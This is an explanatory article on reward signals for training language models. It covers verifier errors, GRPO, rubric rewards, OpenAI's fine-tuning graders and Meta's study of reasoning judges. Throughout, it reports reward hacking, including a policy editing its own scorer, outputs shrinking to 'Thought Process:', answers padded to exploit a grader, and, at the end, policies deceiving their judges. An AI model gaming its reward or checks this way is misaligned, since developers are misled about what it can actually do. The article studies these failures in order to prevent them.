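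The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the team used these preference rewards only in the final 400. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in a longer run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces fell.

The table shows the model's results at each stage. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of another model.

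| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Stage 2, which used only rules, added 15 points on AIME but did little for open-ended requests. Stage 4 improved responses to open-ended requests but did little for AIME. Its gains on open-ended requests may be somewhat overstated, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format. But the full R1 clearly depended on both rules and reward models. Verifiers replaced reward models only for mathematics, code, science and logic.

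### Right answers that a checker rejects

DeepSeek's case for verifiers assumes that their verdicts are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and related problems in training. A verifier can err by giving a correct response no reward (a false negative) or by rewarding an incorrect one (a false positive).

Programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones (false negatives). A program that compares text may treat "0.5" as wrong when the answer key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four configurations of widely used checkers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures. In another audit, 38.5%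 of the 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected were correct.

When these programs accept a maths answer, it is nearly always right. They accept about 86% to 93% of correct maths answers, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, where the same fact can be worded in many ways. DeepSeek avoided that problem by making its 22,000 science questions multiple choice. However, the questions had four to eight options, so a model that guesses blindly gets the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

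Policies can also learn to suit the checker. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which the survey covers, a checker rejected answers in English, and the policy switched to Chinese. The answers were still correct, but no one wanted the change of language that the reward had reinforced.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They have the opposite weakness, because they only catch mistakes that affect those inputs. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

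Someone also has to write the tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that do not publish their tests, and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs to generate test cases. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team then discarded any test on which known correct programs gave the wrong output, and from the rest selected tests that exposed known incorrect programs. This is sensible, but it selects tests that catch mistakes earlier programmers made, and a policy can make new ones. Without such filtering, tests written by a model can be very poor. In one audit in the survey, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites rejected the correct solution.

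Even a formal proof checker has a gap of this kind. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can confirm with certainty that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem someone meant to pose.

So verifiers are objective in a narrow sense. They give the same response the same reward every time, and no one's taste affects the scoring. But people or models used their judgment earlier to choose the answer key, the matching rule and the tests.

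### How accurate a verifier has to be

If errors strike at random, their effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones. A correct response then earns an average reward of 0.8 and an incorrect one earns 0.1. The gap between them, which is what the policy learns from, shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In general:

**J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate**

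With J above zero, the policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers. Rad and colleagues tested this on programming problems, and Gupta and Joshi report that the results agreed with the theory. They also report that, at the same J of 0.3, mostly false positives did more harm than mostly false negatives. The policy scored 14.6 with mostly false positives and 16.0 with mostly false negatives, compared with 20.8 with accurate rewards.

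Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so the formula doesn't fully explain these results.

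How errors are distributed within a group of responses also matters. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards from unit tests. By Gupta and Joshi's account, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference. A group of eight wrong responses has no effect on the policy, even if every reward is reversed. But if only one of the eight wrongly gets a 1, its advantage is about +2.65, which pushes the policy strongly towards a wrong answer.

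The Qwen results need some caution. When other researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, its score on the same set of MATH problems still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for about 4%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but whatever it is, a model that improves on random rewards is a poor choice for testing how accurate rewards need to be.

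#### The September 2026 study of cheap verifiers

The same group's later paper, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough: LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards*, uses AI judges as verifiers to mark medical, legal and financial answers against rubrics. It compares existing judges instead of injecting errors.

They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated each judge's accuracy by comparing its marks with those of three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of criteria the judge marked as met that the expensive model also marked as met, and recall is the share of the expensive model's met criteria that the judge found.

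On the hard medical questions, two judges from Google's Gemma family had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76, yet the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them were equally good. On the wider medical set, GPT oss 20B agreed with the expensive models more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok. Across all three fields, policies trained with the cheaper Gemma judge came within 0.01, on average, of the best policy in each comparison, and marking the answers cost about 99% less than it would have with the expensive models.

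Some judges left a policy worse than it had been before training. LFM2 24B, with an F1 of 0.54, did this to the smallest policy. Qwen3 8B did it to a policy also built on Qwen3 8B, even though its F1 was about 0.76. Based on agreement alone, a developer would have expected Qwen3 8B to do about as well as the cheaper Gemma.

The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its subtitle does, which is that above some level, agreement with a stronger model only weakly predicts which judge will train the best policy. A judge's rate of disagreement with another AI model is also not its error rate. Two human experts found no mistakes in 50 of Claude's marks, but that is a small sample. The researchers ran no controlled repeats to measure how much results vary by chance, and they never trained a policy with one of the expensive judges. They measured agreement on a fixed set of responses and did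 not specifically test whether the policies had learned to exploit their judges.

### When the policy finds the error

That last omission matters because training reinforces whatever earns reward. If an error depends on something in the response, the policy can learn to produce that thing. It can't learn to exploit random errors, because no change in its behaviour makes them more likely.

Gupta and Joshi recount an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the word "python" triggered the reward, the policy's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. The results depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought, multiplied by how often the policy used it at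 the start of training. A checker that is wrong on only one response in a thousand can therefore still ruin training if those responses share a feature the policy can copy.

Policies also find scoring errors that no one planted. One benchmark in the survey gives a model labelled examples and asks for the general rule behind them, but its checker only tests whether the labels are right. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the label of each example instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems. When a small model, Phi-4-mini, could edit the program that scored it, it ended up cheating on 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. One AI judge accepted responses that merely sounded like the start of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" with no answer.

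Not every flaw leads to this. In one experiment with weak unit tests for short Python problems, false positives raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems did not fall, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. This is probably because the tests passed wrong programs for many unrelated reasons, so the policy had no single trick to repeat.

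Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This reconciles most of the conflicting results, including the robustness to random errors that Plesner and colleagues found. But the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Defences are even less certain, because only seven studies tested one against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models.

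### Tasks with no answer to match

Rule-based rewards only work for tasks whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to tell whether they were correct. Lean can now check proofs written in its formal language, but not proofs in ordinary prose. Checking can also be too slow. Testing a change to a large piece of software takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Guo and colleagues say this is why R1 was not much better at them than its predecessor.

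Some researchers do without an answer key by sampling many answers to a question and rewarding those that match the most common one. In one case the most common answer was right only 37% of the time at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Even when the most common answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it and correctly went unrewarded. This method can help on small sets of problems. In a longer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising, because the policy increasingly gave the same wrong answers. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for tasks like writing short stories, where every sample will be different.

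For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. One example in *DeepSeek-R1* is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". A program can check that the poem ends with those words, but not whether the ending is funny.

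## Rubrics as Rewards and OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning: an AI judge gives the score

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model learned from another AI model's choices instead of people's. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, popularized this approach in 2022 with Constitutional AI. Some developers have since dropped the reward model and let an AI judge score the policy's responses directly. Rubrics as Rewards, a method from the labelling company Scale AI, gives the judge a separate checklist for each prompt. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service lets outside developers combine an AI judge's score with a program's in one formula.

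### Constitutional AI: comparisons without labellers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model to handle harmful requests without paying people to label harmful responses. They wrote 16 principles, many of them variations on choosing the less harmful or more ethical response. A model already trained to be helpful answered a large set of harmful prompts, criticized each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. A pretrained model then learned to imitate the rewritten answers.

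For the reinforcement learning stage, this new model wrote two responses to each prompt. A feedback model read the prompt, both responses and one principle, laid out as a multiple-choice question with options A and B. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the label. If the feedback model gives A 80%, the loss for that pair is:

**loss = −0.8 × log P(A preferred) − 0.2 × log P(B preferred)**

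This loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A an 80% chance, which under the Bradley–Terry rule means scoring A higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A single human choice would have shown only that A was better. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

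Anthropic trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than Anthropic's earlier one at a similar level of helpfulness. The earlier policy had learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harm. Policies trained for too long became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

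### How well judges agree with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a general language model picks the same answer as a person. The study used 80 two-part questions on topics such as writing, maths and coding, and collected votes mostly from graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people was near 100% when one of the models being compared was much better than the other, but about 70% when the two were close in quality, as responses from a single policy usually are.

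The same paper measured three biases:

- **Position.** The researchers showed each judge two similar answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in about 24%. Both usually favoured whichever answer came first.
- **Length.** The researchers took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 fell for the padding about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%.
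- **Self-preference.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to call this a bias.

These judges are obsolete, but developers still have to check for the same biases, some of which matter more in training than others. Position bias disappears if the judge scores one response at a time. Self-preference should mostly cancel out within a group, because every response comes from the same policy, though the policy may still drift towards the judge's style. Length varies within a group, so a policy can easily learn to exploit a bias towards longer responses.

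Judges also did badly when grading answers to questions they could have answered themselves. GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 pairs of maths answers, often because a wrong answer misled it. When it first solved each problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference, it misjudged only 3.

### Scoring directly during training

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) used a language model to rate each new response from 1 to 10 during training, so that the scorer wouldn't go out of date as the policy changed. The score was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the score is 7.4. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a policy trained this way to those from a policy trained through a reward model.

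An AI judge is expensive to run because a large model has to read every response. Asking only for a mark out of ten also leaves the criteria for a good answer unspecified, so the judge may apply different ones from one response to the next.

### Writing a rubric for every question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) set those criteria before training began. GPT-4o wrote a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science questions. Each model received the question and a reference answer from the source dataset, with instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria that a reader could check without expert knowledge. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

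Each criterion belongs to one of four categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks. Important ones cover reasoning and completeness, and optional ones cover style or extra depth. Pitfalls, which describe common mistakes, made up 13% of the medical criteria.

The reference answers are meant to stand in for expert knowledge, but some contain very little of it. One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that it dissolves better in ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, so o3-mini must have based most of them on the question and its own knowledge. One criterion requires the response to explain what immulcifiers do, although the word is apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

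### Turning the marks into a reward

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

**reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)**

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of this formula with a single criterion, "matches the known answer", and a weight of 1.

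One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows the dataset's rubric for this question, with marks for an invented response that gives the right dose and calculation but doesn't explain the caution or the risk.

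| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no | 0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 2 | no | 0 |
| Pitfall: does not mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | yes | −1 |

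The points add up to 15 and the weights to 21, so the reward is 15/21, or about 0.71. Mentioning the risk would raise it to 16/21, or about 0.76. A perfect response scores 22/21, slightly more than 1, because the negative weight makes the denominator smaller. This is harmless under GRPO because every response to a prompt has the same denominator, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

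The wording of negative criteria can cause worse trouble. The pitfall in the boric acid rubric has a weight of −1 and is worded as a requirement that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. If the judge applies this literally, a response that avoids the mistake meets the criterion and loses a point.

In their own training runs with this formula, Gunjal and colleagues rephrased pitfalls as things to do, such as "avoids misinformation", and gave them positive weights. They also replaced the numbers in the rubrics with a fixed weight for each category: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. With these weights, the invented response earns 3.4 out of 5.3, or 0.64. The changes more than triple the penalty for failing to mention the risk, from 0.05 to 0.17.

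The researchers also tried what they call implicit aggregation, a version without the formula. The judge reads the whole rubric, including its category labels, and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

### Results in medicine and science

The policy was the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. The main baseline was a policy trained on a plain score out of ten from the same judge. The medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and the science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

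Policies trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond than policies trained on plain marks. These are relative gains, so if a policy trained on plain marks answered 30% of GPQA-Diamond's science questions correctly, a 7% gain would bring that to about 32%. The best method was the implicit one, in which the judge reads the rubric but gives its own overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights were easier to interpret but could be brittle.

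HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also grades responses against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy improved at more than getting high scores from its judge.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

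| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's plain mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, added 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1 points, and one written with a reference answer added 12.0. Much of the benefit attributed to rubrics therefore seems to come from giving the judge something specific to compare responses with, whether a reference answer or a rubric. The paper states that even its weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the reference answer alone, but the difference is 0.3 points.

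Rubrics written by doctors did no better than rubrics written by a model. When models wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the size of the model writing them made little difference. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, those of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to 32.7%, and those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 31.9%. The smallest of these models was about the same size as the one being trained, and its rubrics still gave much better results than a plain score without a rubric.

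#### Which parts of a rubric matter

Rubrics with only the essential criteria led to a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write are seldom relevant. Removing the category labels, which indicate to the judge which criteria matter most, raised the score to 38.8%. Differences of a point or two may well be noise, because what appears to be the same training setup scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. A single generic rubric for all prompts, with criteria such as being concise and containing no factual errors, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

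Rubrics also helped judges, especially small ones, tell good answers from bad ones more accurately. To test this, the researchers took about 3,000 answers approved by doctors and had o3 make each one worse, for instance by removing a safety warning. A judge was correct if it scored the original higher. Deliberate damage is probably easier to spot than the differences between two attempts by the same policy. The rubrics were also probably based on the doctor-approved answers, which would have given the originals an advantage.

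In training, the benefit for small judges was less consistent. Rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family.

### Verifiers and judges in one grader

The rubric formula allows a program, instead of a language model, to check criteria that are simple enough. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone.

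OpenAI made this kind of mixture available to customers through reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). The customer supplies prompts, any reference answers, and a scoring method that OpenAI calls a grader, and OpenAI runs the training. OpenAI announced an early version in December 2024, and in May 2025 it opened the service to verified organizations for its small reasoning model o4-mini. Sharma's *Fine-tuning updates*, the release announcement, reports that an early user, Accordance, improved performance on tax and accounting work by 40%.

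OpenAI's *Graders* documentation describes several types of grader. A string check returns 1 if the response matches or contains a given text and 0 otherwise. A text similarity grader gives partial credit for overlapping wording. A Python grader runs the customer's own code for up to two minutes, without network access. A model grader sends the response to another OpenAI model with written instructions and gets back a number. A multigrader combines the others with a formula, which can use addition, multiplication and functions such as minimum and maximum.

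The choice of grader matters even when a program can check the answer. Microsoft sells the same type of service, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide has an example in which the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. The data includes one solution, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9. A grader that accepts only an exact match to that string would reject 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9, which also makes 100. A few lines of Python could evaluate any expression and accept both.

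### Half marks for a wrong label

The main example in OpenAI's guide is a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each response has a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string check compares the label with the correct one. GPT-4o compares the explanation with a reference explanation and scores it from 0 to 1, using instructions that describe what deserves 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The two parts have equal weight:

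**reward = 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation**

A correct label with an explanation scored at 0.75 earns 0.875. A wrong label with a fluent explanation scored at 1.0 earns 0.5, the same as a correct label with an explanation scored at 0.

That half mark is easier to get than it should be, because GPT-4o's input includes the policy document and the two explanations but not the label. For example, one question asks whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't mention it, so the correct label is "needs review". A response could answer "yes", contradict that answer by explaining that the policy doesn't mention encryption in transit, and still receive full marks for the explanation.

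With equal weights, an answer with the wrong label can at best tie with one that has the correct label. If the label counted for only 0.3, a wrong label with a perfect explanation would earn 0.7, while a correct label with a poor explanation could earn as little as 0.3. The label therefore needs at least half the weight to ensure that a wrong label never outscores a correct one.

The problem is worse when no response to a prompt has the correct label. Suppose all four responses in a group are wrong, and one has an explanation scored at 1.0 while the rest score 0. The rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. OpenAI doesn't name its training algorithm, but under GRPO the first response would have an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. On the questions that are hardest for the policy, training then only pushes it to write explanations that GPT-4o scores highly.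 The explanation score is also easier to exploit than the label score, because the only trick for a string check with three possible labels is to guess the most common one.

Partial credit does help a policy that hardly ever gets the label right, and OpenAI recommends scores that rise smoothly as answers improve. An explanation that describes the policy document accurately may also lead the model to the right label later. But the formula can be stricter, using only operations that OpenAI's multigrader allows:

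| Response | 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation | label × explanation | label × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, explanation 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Correct label, explanation 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong label, explanation 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The formula in the last column gives the same rewards as OpenAI's when the label is correct and zero when it is wrong, so the policy learns nothing from a group with no correct labels. That drawback seems acceptable for a security questionnaire, where a wrong "yes" could mislead a customer, but it may not be for a task where the model starts out almost always wrong.

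### A grader that rewarded padding

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) documents a case of a policy exploiting a model grader. It trains o4-mini to read a description of a patient and answer with one phrase, such as a diagnosis or treatment. The dataset has 100 training cases and 100 test cases, each with a reference answer.

The first grader only compared strings, with a weight of 0.85 on similar wording and 0.15 on an exact match. It gave "gallstone ileus" 0.82 because the reference answer was "gall stone ileus", with a space. It gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 when the answer was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition with similar letters. The reward barely rose during training.

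The next grader was GPT-4.1, which added up points: 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same family of diseases and 0.15 for shared terms. An unrelated answer lost 0.10. Scores rose by as much as 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers were no more accurate. The policy was padding its single-phrase answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. Where the correct answer was "aspirin", it wrote "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin" and more. The rubric gave points for any match and took none away for adding material to a matching answer.

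OpenAI then rewrote the grader's instructions. The new version sorts answers into six levels of clinical similarity, which count for 90% of the score, and includes worked examples of good and bad answers. The trained model averaged 0.72 on the test cases, compared with 0.67 for the original o4-mini. But the same grader produced both the training reward and these test scores, so the improvement could still reflect a subtler version of the same problem. OpenAI also used o3 to check the grader's marks, but advised having experts do this in real projects.

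The improved grader still has flaws. Under its instructions, an answer should lose 0.05 for leaving out an important word such as "acute", but the worked example for "pancreatitis" instead of "acute pancreatitis" gives 0.843, which is the score without the deduction. GPT-4.1 also has to count the letters that differ between two phrases, which a Python grader would do exactly and more cheaply.

In its *Graders* documentation, OpenAI recommends checking whether a policy has learned to exploit the grader by comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. A policy that has done so will get high scores from the grader and low scores from the experts. The next experiment, by Meta, tests what happens when a policy is heavily optimized for a judge's scores.

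### Experts have to agree on the answer

RFT could use an AI judge, but OpenAI did not intend it for matters of taste. OpenAI states in its guide that the method "requires expert graders to agree on the ideal output from the model". *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, also from OpenAI, adds that if two careful people often disagree about the solution, the task is "too fuzzy", and the customer should rewrite the prompt, add context or split the task until experts agree. Its examples include medical billing codes, tax analysis and computer code that has to pass tests.

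In these tasks the judge only has to recognize a known answer when it is worded differently, which strict string matching can't do. This is much easier than deciding what a good answer is, as InstructGPT's reward model had to. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed so often that much of what they judged would probably be too fuzzy for RFT.

The documentation is not entirely consistent about this, since the same guide lists style among the objectives RFT can serve. Other companies give different advice. Microsoft (2026) advises against using RFT for style or tone, and recommends string checks and code by default, with model graders for outputs a simple check can't handle. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is more permissive. Its *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) presents AI judges as suitable for "subjective tasks such as instruction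 following or chatbot interactions".

### OpenAI's wind-down

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, including RFT. Organizations that had never used it lost access that day. From July 2, only those that had run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could start new training. According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining customers will not be able to start new training from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

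RFT was due to end sooner. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model RFT supported, and its fine-tuned versions.

The timeline gives no reason for the closure. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. OpenAI also said that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". These reasons apply to fine-tuning in general, and the quoted passages don't mention graders or reward hacking.

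Other cloud companies still offered the method in mid-2026. Microsoft offered it for o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, along with Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a similar service in which customers define their own reward functions.

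## Meta's test of AI judges as training rewards

The judges in Rubrics as Rewards and in OpenAI's fine-tuning service were general-purpose models following written instructions. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge, and several teams have trained judges to reason before scoring. In March 2026, researchers at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning judges provide better rewards than judges that score immediately. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned very high scores by deceiving them.

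### How judges learn to reason

Judging can itself be a task with a checkable answer. If a developer already knows which of two responses is better, a program can compare the judge's verdict with the known answer and return a reward. The developer can then train the judge with RLVR, even if the responses are essays or advice that no program could score.

The labels don't have to come from people. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs of responses for *J1*, a method from Meta, with one response in each pair worse by design. For 5,000 maths problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a language model altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse response to the original. The judge wrote out its reasoning and then named a winner. To counter position bias, J1 showed the judge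 each pair in both orders, and one of the rewards required the right verdict both times.

The trained judges listed criteria, wrote their own reference answers and rechecked the responses. On one benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy at recognizing correct answers rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. Its accuracy at predicting which response people preferred rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The 8-billion-parameter judge gained about four points on each measure.

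In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write its own principles for each question, critique the responses against them, and score each response from 1 to 10. The judge received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the response labelled best, and −1 otherwise. A developer can run the trained judge many times on the same responses and add up each response's scores. With 32 runs, the total can range from 32 to 320, so it can separate responses that would tie in a single run. A second model can filter out runs with poor reasoning.

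*Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes a later Meta method that trains the judge on responses from the same policy it will later score. The judge earns a reward when its score for a response matches a teacher's score. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the judge first and then the policy.

### Meta's experiment

In all three methods, a judge learns from responses that already exist. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy writes new responses to raise its score. They borrowed Gao and colleagues' design for measuring over-optimization, which treats one model's scores as the truth. Their "gold-standard judge" was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They trained smaller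 judges to predict these scores, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores and used the gold-standard judge to check the results.

The smaller judges were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 164,000 scored responses. Non-reasoning judges learned to give a score straight away. Reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters, because they cost more to train and run. They first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

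**reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81**

A judge that is off by 3 points earns 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89, and one that is off by the maximum of 9 earns 0. An invalid score earns −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers properly, cutting the share of badly formatted outputs from 5% to 10% down to less than 1%.

The policies started from three chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, writing eight responses to each prompt. A full run with a reasoning judge took about five days on 64 GPUs, half of them dedicated to the judge.

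Before any policy training, the two kinds of judge looked about equally good. The researchers compared their scores with the gold-standard judge's on 738 test examples, using a scale on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge reached 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9.

### High scores from deceptive outputs

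Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their scores from the gold-standard judge peaked and then fell, as the gold scores had in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Larger training judges led to a higher peak and a later fall, but all these policies were reward hacking severely by the end.

When reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters supplied the training reward, the gold-standard judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. If the researchers had looked only at scores, they would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

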